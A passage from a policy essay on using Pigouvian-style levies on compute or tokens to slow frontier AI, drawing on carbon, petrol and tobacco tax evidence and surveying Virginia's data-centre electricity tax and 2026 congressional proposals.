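Power companies could make such a large change because Britain already had gas-fired stations with capacity to spare. Suppose it costs €35 to produce a megawatt-hour of electricity from coal, which emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and €45 to produce it from gas, which emits 0.4 tonnes. With a tax of €5.9 a tonne, coal costs about €40 and gas about €47, so coal stations still run first. At €26, coal costs about €58 and gas about €55, so gas stations run first. Each megawatt-hour that moves from coal to gas produces less than half the emissions, and customers receive the same electricity. A single elasticity would describe this response badly, because emissions in the example barely change until the tax reaches €20 and then fall sharply.

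*Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization in the UK*, a summary from the Swedish research centre Misum, suggests that other countries could repeat Britain's result if they have enough idle gas capacity to replace coal.

### British Columbia and the lack of a quick substitute

The Canadian province of British Columbia introduced a carbon tax in 2008 that covers about 70% of its emissions. Estimates of the tax's effect are fairly small. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues estimate an average reduction of 5.4%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 9.6%. A 2020 working paper by Pretis, which Green reviews, used difference-in-differences, synthetic controls and a search for sudden breaks in the data. Pretis found no reduction in the province's total emissions, but a 5% reduction in transport emissions.

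Those two findings can both be true. If transport produces 40% of a province's emissions, a 5% cut in transport emissions lowers the total by only 2%, which is easy to miss among ordinary economic fluctuations. The tax may therefore have reduced emissions even if no fall in the total was detected.

The response was probably weak partly because British Columbia already generated most of its electricity from hydropower, so it had few coal stations to replace. Most of its emissions came from vehicles, buildings and industry, where switching to a cleaner option usually means buying a new car, furnace or production line. The contrast between Sweden and Britain suggests the same explanation. Sweden's carbon tax averaged $103 a tonne over the years studied and reduced transport emissions by about 6%. Britain's averaged $22 a tonne and reduced power-station emissions by 20% to 26%.

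Nobody has tested this explanation properly, because the schemes also differed in their other climate policies, their timing and the methods researchers used. *Under what conditions and why is carbon pricing effective?* reviews 80 evaluations of 21 schemes and sorts the possible reasons for success into nine mechanisms, so substitutes probably explain only part of that success. But they are the part that matters most for AI, because a substitute can reduce what a government taxes without slowing the activity behind it.

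### What could replace taxed compute

A developer could cut its bill for a levy on compute by improving its algorithms, moving work to another country, using smaller models or doing less research, but only doing less research would slow frontier AI.

Better algorithms are the closest equivalent to the French boilers. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on compute for research, and a team of engineers costing $220 million a year could get the same research done with 20% less compute. Without a levy the team would save $200 million, so the laboratory doesn't hire it. A levy that raises the price of compute by 25% increases the saving to $250 million, so the laboratory hires the team. Compute use falls by 20%, which gives an elasticity of −0.8, twice the usual estimate for cigarettes, but the research continues at the same pace.

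Real laboratories may have fewer such options left. A company that is short of chips already has a strong reason to save compute, and may have hired that team long ago. In that case it would face a harder choice between paying the levy and cutting back.

Moving work abroad would lower the taxed total while the same research continued. A switch to smaller models may or may not be a slowdown. If a levy covers more than R&D compute, a developer could reduce its tax by serving customers with a smaller model, without cutting its research. It might even give the spare chips to its researchers. But a developer that abandons a large training run and settles for a weaker model than it had planned is slowing down, even if it describes the decision as a move to smaller models.

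There is little evidence that carbon prices slow the economic activity that produces emissions. Colmer and colleagues detected no loss of output in France, and Andersson found no credible link between Sweden's tax and slower economic growth. These results are encouraging for climate policy because they suggest that countries can cut emissions without becoming poorer. In AI, the same pattern would mean that a tax reduced compute use without slowing progress.

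But carbon prices have usually been low, and most of the French manufacturers received their permits free. Fewer than ten of the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis covered schemes with average prices above $30 a tonne. Researchers therefore know little about how companies respond to a price high enough to threaten their plans, and a levy to slow AI would probably need to be that high.

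## Setting the rate when enacted levies fall short of estimated harm

Pigou's reasoning implies that a corrective levy should equal the external cost of one more unit of the taxed activity. For carbon dioxide, this is called the social cost of carbon, which economists have estimated since at least the early 1990s. Most governments charge far less. The average carbon price in 2026 is about a twelfth of the US government's most recent estimate of the harm, and most of the world's emissions carry no price. A government setting a levy on frontier AI could face similar pressure to charge too little, and it would have no credible estimate of the harm to guide the rate.

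### Putting a price on a tonne of carbon dioxide

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) last estimated the social cost of carbon in 2023. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) follows four steps:

1. Project population, income and emissions as far ahead as 2300.
2. Run a climate model with those emissions, run it again with an extra pulse of carbon dioxide, and compare the temperatures.
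3. Convert the extra warming into money, including lost harvests, damage to health and flooded property. EPA used three different damage models and averaged the results.
4. Discount the future damage to find what it is worth today.

The last step, discounting, matters a great deal because the damage continues for centuries. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide causes $1,000 of damage in 100 years' time. At a discount rate of 2.5% a year, that damage counts as $85 today. At 2% it counts as $138, and at 1.5% as $226. EPA's rates change over time with economic growth, but they start near these three values. For a tonne emitted in 2020, they give social costs of $120, $190 and $340. *The Social Cost of Carbon*, a National Center for Energy Analytics critique of the whole exercise, calculates that the central figure rises to $212 for a tonne emitted in 2025, or about $255 after inflation.

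EPA thinks its estimates are probably too low, because the models leave out most of the damage from extreme weather, tipping points and more acidic oceans. Such omissions can be large. Good Morning America's *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (2026) reports a Scripps Institution of Oceanography study in which including harm to the ocean raised the estimate by $46.20 a tonne, to $97.20. That is still only about half of EPA's central figure, so the other assumptions matter at least as much.

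### How far the estimates disagree

*Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. The median was $39 a tonne, but the mean was $132 because a minority of studies produced very high estimates. Discounting explained more of the variation than any other factor.

Moore and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who had produced the estimates. These experts thought the published figures were too low, mainly because the models left out some kinds of damage and used high discount rates. When Moore and colleagues reweighted the estimates to match the experts' preferred assumptions, the mean rose to $283, with a range from $32 to $874.

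Published estimates of the social cost of carbon may be too high or too low. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (2024) found that some journals prefer to publish higher estimates, which inflates the average. But *Meta-emulation* (Tol, 2025) corrected the assumptions in published models to match current research on climate damage, discounting and attitudes to risk, and arrived at a higher social cost than the literature reports.

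Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimated much greater harm. They studied natural swings in global temperature, which track extreme weather more closely than a single country's temperature does. They concluded that 1°C of warming lowers world output by more than 20% in the long run, and that a tonne of carbon dioxide does more than $1,200 of harm. The EDHEC Climate Institute places their damage estimates at the upper end of the current range.

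The official American figure has also changed with each new president. In 2019, under Donald Trump, EPA used values of $1 to $8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). EPA got them by counting only harm inside the United States and discounting it at 3% or 7% a year. Under Joe Biden, EPA applied its much higher figures to a December 2023 rule on oil and gas.

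After Trump returned to office, the White House abandoned a standard figure for the social cost of carbon (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to consider emissions only where the law plainly requires it. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (2025), he also told them not to put a dollar value on the damage, because the uncertainties "are too great".

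Leaving out an uncertain harm usually has the same effect as pricing it at zero. A federal appeals court made this point in 2008, when it rejected a fuel economy rule that had ignored the benefits of lower emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied, but held that the value was "certainly not zero". A government that based an AI levy on an official estimate of risk could expect the same kind of dispute over the estimate, and the next government could change the rate by changing the assumptions.

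### What governments charge for carbon

Governments now run 87 carbon taxes and permit markets, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), which announced the findings of its latest *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing*. Those taxes and markets cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. Counting the other 71% at zero, the average over all emissions is about $6 a tonne (0.29 × $21).

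The table compares both averages with the estimates of harm, with the figures from EPA and from Moore and colleagues raised by 20% for inflation since 2020.

| Estimate of harm | Harm per tonne | Average price where charged, as a share of harm | Average over all emissions, as a share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of published estimates (Moore and colleagues) | $47 | 45% | 13% |
| Mean of published estimates (Moore and colleagues) | $158 | 13% | 4% |
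| EPA, for 2025 emissions | $255 | 8% | 2% |
| Reweighted mean (Moore and colleagues) | $340 | 6% | 2% |
| Bilal and Känzig | Over $1,200 | Under 2% | About 0.5% |

Enacted prices therefore fall short even of the median estimate, which is low by expert standards. The gap varies by region. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* reports an average price of $68 in Europe and Central Asia, about a quarter of EPA's figure. The World Bank found that the average price had doubled in a decade. Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions* reports that only 7% of carbon dioxide emissions had a price in 2010.

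These ratios show that a good estimate of harm has rarely been enough to produce a matching tax. They leave out other things many governments do about climate change, such as subsidising clean energy and regulating cars and power stations.

### Petrol, alcohol and tobacco

Petrol taxes have been set both below and above their estimated best rates. Ian Parry and Kenneth Small (2005), in *Does Britain or the United States Have the Right Gasoline Tax?*, estimated the best rate for each country from the costs of congestion, accidents and pollution, and from the tax's effects on the rest of the tax system. Their estimate was $1.01 a gallon for the United States, more than twice the actual rate, and $1.34 for Britain, slightly less than half the actual rate.

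Climate change added only a few cents to those figures. The National Center for Energy Analytics calculates that, at EPA's 2025 estimate, climate damage alone would justify a tax of $2.27 a gallon. The US federal petrol tax is 18.4 cents. Congress set that rate in 1993 and didn't link it to inflation, which has since cut the tax's real value by more than half.

Willard Manning and colleagues (1989), in *The Taxes of Sin*, made a similar comparison for alcohol and tobacco in the United States. Alcohol taxes covered only about half of the costs that drinkers imposed on other people, while tobacco taxes roughly covered the net costs that smokers imposed. Smokers' medical care cost other people money, but many smokers died early and so collected less in pensions.

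American cigarette taxes have risen a lot since then, and on this reasoning they may now exceed the harm to others. That result depends on counting an early death as a saving, which many people object to, and on treating harm to a smoker's family as a private matter. Governments also tax cigarettes because they want smokers to quit for their own sake, which can justify a higher rate. Similarly, a government determined to slow frontier AI might choose a rate for that purpose, whatever the estimated harm.

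### What kept carbon taxes low

Voters and opposition parties have stopped several carbon taxes at rates well below most estimates of the harm. The table compares five cases of backlash with Sweden, which reached a much higher rate.

| Place | Rate per tonne | Use of the money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$24 in 2013–14 | Income tax cuts and higher benefits, among other uses | Parliament repealed it in 2014, after two years |
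| France | €44.60 in 2018 | Mostly the general budget | The government cancelled further increases |
| Washington State, 2016 ballot | $15, then $25, rising slowly | Lower taxes and payments to low-paid workers | About 59% voted against |
| Washington State, 2018 ballot | $15, rising by $2 a year | Clean energy and other environmental projects | About 57% voted against |
| Canada | C$80 in 2024 | About 90% returned, mostly to households | The government ended the consumer charge in 2025 |
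| Sweden | About SEK 1,200 (roughly $130) in 2020 | General budget, alongside cuts in other taxes | Still in force |

In Australia, Julia Gillard ruled out a carbon tax before the 2010 election, then introduced a carbon price in 2012. Tony Abbott made its repeal a central promise of his successful 2013 campaign. France's carbon tax was due to reach €55 a tonne in 2019 and €86.20 by 2022. Oil prices had already made fuel expensive when the "yellow vest" protests began in November 2018, and the government abandoned the next increase within weeks.

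Washington's voters rejected two proposals that would have used the money differently, so changing the use was not enough to win them over. In 2021 the state's legislature created a permit market without putting it to a vote. The market opened in 2023, and permits sold for more than $50 a tonne at several auctions that year, well above the starting rates voters had rejected. In 2024, about 62% of voters opposed a ballot proposal to repeal it. Permit costs reach drivers through fuel prices, as a tax would, but they are harder to see. Voters may also have been reluctant to lose projects the permits were already funding.

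Canada is the best test of whether rebates protect a carbon tax from political opposition. Most households received more in rebates than they paid directly in the tax. Yet the opposition Conservatives campaigned for years to "axe the tax", and Mark Carney's Liberal government set the consumer rate to zero from 1 April 2025. It kept a carbon price for large industrial plants. British Columbia dropped its own consumer tax on the same day. H2 Bulletin reports that worldwide carbon tax revenue fell 20% in 2025, largely because of Canada's decision.

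Part of the problem was that many people underestimated their rebates, as Matto Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) found when they surveyed people in Canada and Switzerland for *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*. Telling people the true amount raised support slightly in Switzerland, but in Canada it may have reduced support, especially among Conservative voters. Rebates may still have helped the Canadian charge survive for six years and quadruple from its initial C$20, but they didn't make it politically safe.

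Sweden introduced its carbon tax in 1991 at SEK 250 a tonne, as part of a reform that also cut income tax, and raised the rate gradually over three decades. Many homes could switch to district heating, which increasingly burned wood waste instead of oil. Industry paid a lower rate for most of the period. By 2020 the household rate had reached about two-thirds of EPA's estimate of the harm for that year, even though Sweden offered no rebate. This suggests that gradual increases and good alternatives can matter more than rebates, although the evidence comes from only one country.

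An AI levy may avoid some of this trouble because very few people buy compute for training frontier models, whereas millions of voters buy petrol every week. Customers might notice if developers passed the cost on through subscriptions, but a levy on R&D compute would mainly provoke a handful of companies and their investors. They have more money and better access to ministers than most drivers do. The carbon episodes are therefore a better guide to a broad tax on AI services than to a narrow levy on frontier development.

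### Pricing a small chance of catastrophe

Carbon dioxide does its damage a little at a time, and researchers can observe some of it already. The main argument for slowing frontier AI concerns an event that has never happened. The usual approach is to multiply its probability by the loss it would cause:

expected harm = probability × loss

Suppose frontier developers together use 10²⁸ FLOP of R&D compute in a year and pay $10 billion for it, or $1 for every 10¹⁸ FLOP. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. The levy that covers the expected harm then depends on the chance that the year's work causes the catastrophe:

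| Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Levy per 10¹⁸ FLOP | Levy as a share of the price of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 million | $0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $1 | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | $1 trillion | $100 | 10,000% |

The first levy would hardly change a developer's plans, and the last would end most frontier research. Informed people disagree about the risk by at least this much, and there is no record of past catastrophes to settle the question. By comparison, the top of Moore and colleagues' range for carbon is 27 times the bottom.

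The size of the loss is just as open to argument. US agencies value a life at close to $10 million when they assess safety rules. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, the loss at $10 million each would be $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of it would justify a levy of 800% instead of 1%. Counting future generations would raise the levy further. But agencies derive the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and that value may mean little when applied to the whole of humanity.

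Averaging expert opinions doesn't solve the problem either. If nine experts put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and the tenth puts it at 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, so one person's opinion raises the levy a hundredfold. Moore and colleagues found a milder version of this in the carbon estimates, where a few very high values raise the mean far above the median.

Even if people agreed on the probability, they could not derive a defensible rate per FLOP from it. The example spreads the risk evenly over all the compute used in a year, but the harm per FLOP varies from run to run, and compute spent on making models safer could reduce the risk. If a rival would have trained the same model three months later, stopping the first company removes only the risk from having the model three months earlier. To set the rate properly, a government would need to know what each run would produce and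 what every competitor would do next.

Governments could instead choose the slowdown they want and set the tax to achieve it. EPA notes that some climate researchers take this approach, estimating the cost of meeting a fixed emissions limit rather than the harm each tonne does. For a developer whose compute triples every year, a one-year delay means using two-thirds less compute than it otherwise would. If the elasticity is −0.8, so that each further 1% rise in price cuts compute use by about 0.8%, the price would have to roughly quadruple, which means a tax of about 300%. With the −0.4 elasticity typical of cigarettes, the tax would have to be about 1,500%.

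Those two answers differ by a factor of five, compared with 10,000 for the rates based on harm. Neither elasticity was measured on AI developers, and if investors paid the whole tax, even a rate of 1,500% might not be enough. But a government could watch how much compute developers bought and adjust the rate, whereas it could never check its guess at the probability of a catastrophe.

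## Measuring the AI levies enacted and proposed so far

Delaying a frontier developer by a year might take a 300% tax on compute, and no government has tried anything close to that. The nearest thing to an AI levy in force in the United States is Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity use, which adds perhaps half a per cent to the cost of running an AI chip. Members of Congress proposed several larger charges in 2026, which became more likely to pass after the November elections. But the sponsors mostly want revenue, jobs or lower electricity bills, and few of their proposals would make R&D compute much more expensive.

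### Virginia's tax on data-centre electricity

Virginia is the largest data-centre market in the world, partly because it exempts data centres from sales tax on their equipment. In 2026 the state Senate tried to end the exemption in January 2027, eight years early. Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats objected that repeal would amount to breaking a contract, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. The dispute held up the state budget for months. Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026) reports that legislators compromised on 22 June, keeping the exemption and taxing electricity instead.

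A Virginia law, the General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), taxes electricity at $0.011 per kilowatt-hour from 1 July 2026 until 1 July 2028. It applies to data centres with at least a megawatt of power and cooling capacity, except those that mainly provide internet access or communication services. A data centre that stores bank records therefore pays the same rate as one that trains a frontier model. Whoever pays the utility bill owes the tax, as do operators that generate their own electricity, even from wind or solar power.

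Virginia keeps at most $600 million a year from its tax on data centre electricity and refunds the rest in proportion to what each operator paid. In an example from National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026), the tax brings in $650 million in a year, so operators get $50 million back and one that paid 1% of the total receives $500,000. The article infers from the cap and the expiry date that Virginia wants to balance its budget, not discourage data centres. States that tax cigarettes and alcohol to discourage their use generally don't limit how much they collect.

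Spanberger announced the first $25 million in October. Officials expected the total for the same two months to reach $90 million or more once utilities with older payment systems had paid, according to WVTF's *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (2026). At $90 million every two months, the tax would raise $540 million a year, slightly less than the cap.

### What the tax adds to the price of compute

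Suppose an accelerator, the specialised chip that does most AI work, draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the server and cooling. The tax then adds about 1.5 cents to each hour of use. That raises the price by 0.5% if the accelerator rents for $3 an hour, and by only 1.5% even if it rents for $1.

The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, calculates that a 100-megawatt facility running at 90% of its maximum load would owe about $8.7 million a year in tax before any refund. On the same assumptions, the facility would hold about 64,000 accelerators, which would cost about $1.7 billion a year to rent, so the tax would be about 0.5% of the rental cost.

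Virginia's electricity tax would delay a developer whose compute triples every year by less than a day and a half, assuming an elasticity of −0.8 and that the developer does all its work in Virginia. An electricity tax alone would have to be about $6.40 per kilowatt-hour, nearly 600 times Virginia's rate, to raise the rental price of compute by 300%.

### What happens above $600 million

The tax reaches its cap when data centres use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, which the Uptime Institute equates to a constant load of 6.23 gigawatts. Virginia had 6.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in operation in mid-2025 and more than 24 gigawatts planned, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Deadlocked on Data Center Tax Incentive* (2026). Data centres don't run at full capacity constantly, but modest growth would push their electricity use past the cap.

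| Taxable electricity in a year | Tax before refunds | Refunds | Tax per kilowatt-hour after refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion kWh | $440 million | None | 1.1 cents |
| 54.5 billion kWh | $600 million | None | 1.1 cents |
| 80 billion kWh | $880 million | $280 million | 0.75 cents |
| 109 billion kWh | $1.2 billion | $600 million | 0.55 cents |

Above the cap, the industry pays $600 million however much it grows. An operator that uses more electricity still pays more, because its share of the total rises, but its rate per kilowatt-hour falls as other operators expand. If a tax is supposed to reflect the strain on the grid, its rate should stay the same or rise as that strain grows.

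### The tax break Virginia kept

The exemption spares data centres a 5.3% sales tax on servers and software. Louise Lucas, the Virginia senator who led the campaign against it, told Broadband Breakfast that the exemption costs the state about $1.9 billion a year, up from $1.4 million at the start. If her figure is right, the electricity tax recovers at most 32% of that.

Other estimates put the exemption's cost somewhat lower. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, reports that data centres made $33.2 billion of exempt purchases in the 2025 fiscal year. Sales tax at 5.3% on those purchases would have been $1.76 billion, so the electricity tax would recover 34% of that if it raised the full $600 million. Wingfield also cites a state audit commission's estimate that each dollar of forgone tax brings back 48 cents in other state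 revenue. After subtracting that revenue, the exemption's net cost is about $1 billion on Lucas's figure, and the electricity tax recovers about 60% of it, so Virginia still subsidises the industry overall.

If a single accelerator and its share of the server cost $40,000, the exemption saves the buyer $2,120, while the electricity tax costs about $135 a year. The tax would take nearly 16 years to cancel that saving, but under the law it lasts only two. Many other states have similar exemptions. Virginia's legislators have asked a committee to review the state's exemption and to recommend by 15 December 2026 how the state could raise more from data centres, so both the tax and the exemption may change.

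### A federal tax that rises with unemployment

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044), which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced on 6 August 2026, would tax AI companies directly. A company would pay whichever is larger, 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain transactions with affiliated companies (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Both rates would rise if unemployment exceeded 5%. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure.

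A company with $10 billion of AI revenue would owe $300 million under the revenue calculation. It would owe more under the token calculation only if its tokens were worth over $15 billion, which could happen if it offered a lot of free use or used its own models heavily.

AI agents now do part of the research at the frontier, so it matters whether a levy counts a company's own use. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes the first tax base as the value of the tokens companies sell. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, describes it as the market value of the tokens companies process. A tax on processed tokens could cover a laboratory's internal agents, although PolicyRisk adds that the bill excludes some research uses.

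For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the bill instead taxes the company using the model, and only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. This rule fits the aims Casar described in The American Prospect, which are to slow job losses and fund new work. It matters less for slowing frontier AI because it taxes the companies that use a model and not the laboratory that trained it.

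The bill would probably have little effect on the frontier at its starting rates. If a developer's revenue would otherwise triple every year, losing 3% of it would set the company back about ten days. A severe recession would raise the rate whether or not AI had become more dangerous, because the rate depends on the job market. If AI models advanced quickly without eliminating many jobs, the rate would stay the same.

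### A fixed charge per token

The investor Mark Cuban has proposed that commercial AI providers pay a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, which Digital Today describes as similar to a sales tax. Open-source models and models that people run on their own devices would be exempt.

A fixed charge weighs most heavily on cheap models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also offered two smaller versions, at these list prices for the text the models produce:

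| Model | Price per million output tokens | A 50-cent tax as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $10.00 | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | $2.00 | 25% |
| GPT-5 nano | $0.40 | 125% |

The charge would be an even larger share of the price of input tokens, the text customers send to the models, because they cost less. It would add 40% to GPT-5's input price and 1,000% to GPT-5 nano's. Prices have changed since then, but Cuban's tax would still encourage customers to move from small models to the most capable ones, or to open-source models that are exempt from the tax. A percentage tax like Casar's would leave the relative prices of commercial models unchanged.

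Tokens are also a poor unit to tax. The AI Daily Brief summarises a critique by David Friedman, who points out that a million tokens might produce spam or valuable legal analysis. Two companies could also owe different amounts for the same work, because providers divide text into tokens differently and the same content can take two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English.

### Congress after the November elections

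Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Several had campaigned to restrict data centres or make them pay more of their costs, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (Akin, 2026) reports that voters backed limits on data centres in 52 of the 53 local ballot measures decided by mid-November.

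The result gives more influence to Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, which writes tax law. In August, a white paper by his staff (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) proposed taxing the gross receipts of data-centre operators at a "low single-digit rate". His later draft bill does not specify a rate. Senator Elizabeth Warren helped release the draft and has separately called for a tax on AI companies based partly on the energy their data centres use. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% levy on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares.

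Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) and Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describe several more:

| Sponsor | What Congress would tax | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wyden | Gross revenue of data centres | Undecided, but higher for those serving the largest cloud companies |
| Gallego | Gross revenue of data centres | 10% |
| Salinas | Electricity at data centres above 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
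| Moreno | State and local incentives for data centres | 100% |

Ruben Gallego's 10% tax would raise the price of compute more than any other levy in the table that is charged on use at a stated rate. If data centres passed all of it on to a developer that rents its compute, and the elasticity were −0.8, the delay would be about 25 days. A company that trains models in its own data centres might avoid much of the tax, because it doesn't bill itself for research. In his white paper, Wyden promises measures against avoidance, but weak measures would favour Google, which owns many of its data centres, over laboratories that rent.

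Several of the same senators would also stop data centres from using bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the first year. For a profitable company that buys $1 billion of chips, an immediate deduction is worth $210 million at the 21% corporate tax rate. Spread evenly over five years, starting in the first, the deduction would be worth about $181 million at a discount rate of 8%. Losing the $29 million difference would be equivalent to a 2.9% increase in the price of the chips, several times the effect of Virginia's tax.

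This would affect OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI mostly through the prices their suppliers charge. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that the three aren't profitable and so don't pay federal corporate income tax. Wyden's draft would also deny data-centre investments the research credit, a tax break for research spending.

None of these proposals had become law by late November, and sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Mayer Brown thinks Congress is unlikely to pass a data-centre tax on its own but could attach one to a highway bill or an increase in the debt limit. Akin expects Democrats to need four or five Republican votes in the Senate. They would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and he has repeatedly opposed mandatory federal limits on AI. Akin thinks Congress is more likely to end existing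 tax breaks than to pass a new tax.

### Fees and tariffs on chips

The federal government already charges for some AI chips, mainly those going to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales there in return for export licences. Straight Arrow News' *‘ULTIMATE wealth tax’* reported that the deal could bring in up to $3 billion that year, which implies sales of about $20 billion.

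In January 2026 the White House announced a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI308. The tariff exempted chips for American data centres, startups and several other domestic uses, and largely worked as a charge on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

Both charges therefore spared the companies most likely to set the next record. They may have raised costs for Chinese developers, but they also came with permission to buy chips that the US government had previously blocked. A 15% fee on a legal sale restricts a buyer much less than a ban. The fee's effect is also hard to measure because it came with this permission, so sales could rise even if the fee discouraged some buyers.

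### How AI customers respond to price

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how customers respond to AI prices, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and from Microsoft's cloud business. Its preliminary estimates put the short-run price elasticity slightly beyond −1, meaning that a 10% price rise would cut token use by a little more than 10%. That is over twice the usual response for cigarettes. Some of the drop in token use may come from customers switching between models, in which case a tax on every model would have a smaller effect.

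Demand for tokens is a poor guide to demand for R&D compute. A customer weighs the price of tokens against the value of one task, while a laboratory uses R&D compute to build a model it can sell to all its customers.

A token tax could speed up research for a while. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its compute to serve customers and 40% for research. A 10% tax, which the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo has said his firm would be willing to pay, might reduce customers' use by a tenth. That would free 6% of the laboratory's compute. If researchers used it all, their share would rise from 40% to 46%, an increase of 15%. The laboratory would also lose about a tenth of its revenue, so it might buy fewer chips later. The tax would slow research only once the effect of buying fewer chips outweighed the freed compute, and only if investors didn't replace the lost revenue.

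Virginia's tax won't supply the missing evidence. Economists could compare data-centre growth there with growth in states without such a tax, but they would struggle to isolate the tax's effect. The tax is small and short-lived, companies plan data centres years ahead, and voters elsewhere started restricting data centres in the same year.

### The dispute over slowing AI

Many critics assume that slower AI would be a loss. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel object that lawmakers started choosing taxes before deciding what the taxes should accomplish. Leddy reports that they think an AI-specific tax would slow adoption without raising enough to deal with the national debt. They would rather change how the government taxes capital in general.

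Someone who wants to slow the frontier might share their doubts for a different reason. If hospitals and small businesses use less AI while laboratories keep training larger models, the public loses some of the benefits and keeps most of the risk. Slower adoption is therefore a poor sign that the levy is working.

In a commentary published by Fortune (2026), the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours broad taxes at low rates, uses history to argue against narrow levies. The early United States relied on tariffs and excise taxes because officials could collect them easily at ports and distilleries. Better administration later let the government tax income and consumption more broadly. This is a good objection to a token tax meant to pay for public services, but a weaker one to a corrective levy, which has to be narrow to discourage one activity and leave others alone.

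Supporters of AI levies tend to justify them on grounds of fairness or revenue, as Irwin and colleagues do for their token surcharge. Ramzanali argues that the current tax code helps pay for the AI boom, and says taxes could make data centres cover the costs they impose on their neighbours. He also mentions discouraging speculative investment, which comes closer to slowing frontier AI, but he doesn't recommend any of the 34 options he lists.

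The sharpest disagreement about the likely effect concerns data-centre subsidies. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants to abolish them and predicts companies will build anyway because demand is so strong. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that even Virginia's new tax could make the state less attractive to investors. Both could be right, because a company that has already decided to build can still choose the cheapest state. A small tax might move a data centre from Virginia to Ohio without reducing the compute available to any laboratory.

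## Choosing a base and threshold that firms cannot design around

Companies usually respond to a tax by looking for the cheapest way to pay less of it. Soft drink makers in Britain took sugar out of their drinks, as the government had hoped, but American tobacco companies changed the label on the packet. An AI levy could produce either kind of response, depending on what the government measures and where it sets the threshold.

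### Notches and kinks

A notch is a threshold at which the whole tax bill jumps. Under Virginia's electricity tax, for example, a data centre with slightly less than a megawatt of capacity owes nothing, while one that uses a full megawatt around the clock owes about $96,000 a year. A kink changes only the rate on further units, as when part of someone's income falls into a higher tax band.

Suppose a government taxes training compute at $1 million per unit, with a threshold of 100 units per model. Each unit is worth $5 million more to the developer than it costs, up to the model's planned size. With a notch, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold owes tax on every unit, while with a kink the developer owes tax only on the units above 100.

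| Planned size | Gain from going past 100 units | Tax with a notch | Tax with a kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 units | $50 million | $110 million | $10 million |
| 120 units | $100 million | $120 million | $20 million |
| 130 units | $150 million | $130 million | $30 million |

With the notch, developers planning 110 or 120 units do better by stopping at 100. The gain from the extra units equals the tax at 125 units, so nobody builds a model between 100 and 125, and models planned for that range bunch at 100 instead. With the kink, all three developers build as planned. A kink can still cause some bunching among developers whose extra units are worth less than the tax on them, but it doesn't leave an empty range.

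The notch leads developers to shrink some models, but it also makes cheating at the threshold much more profitable. A developer that passes off a 110-unit model as a 100-unit one saves $110 million with the notch and $10 million with the kink. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) acknowledges that notches may be easier to administer and to notice than smooth schedules, but economists generally dislike them because they reward tiny changes so heavily.

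### How Britain's drinks lost their sugar

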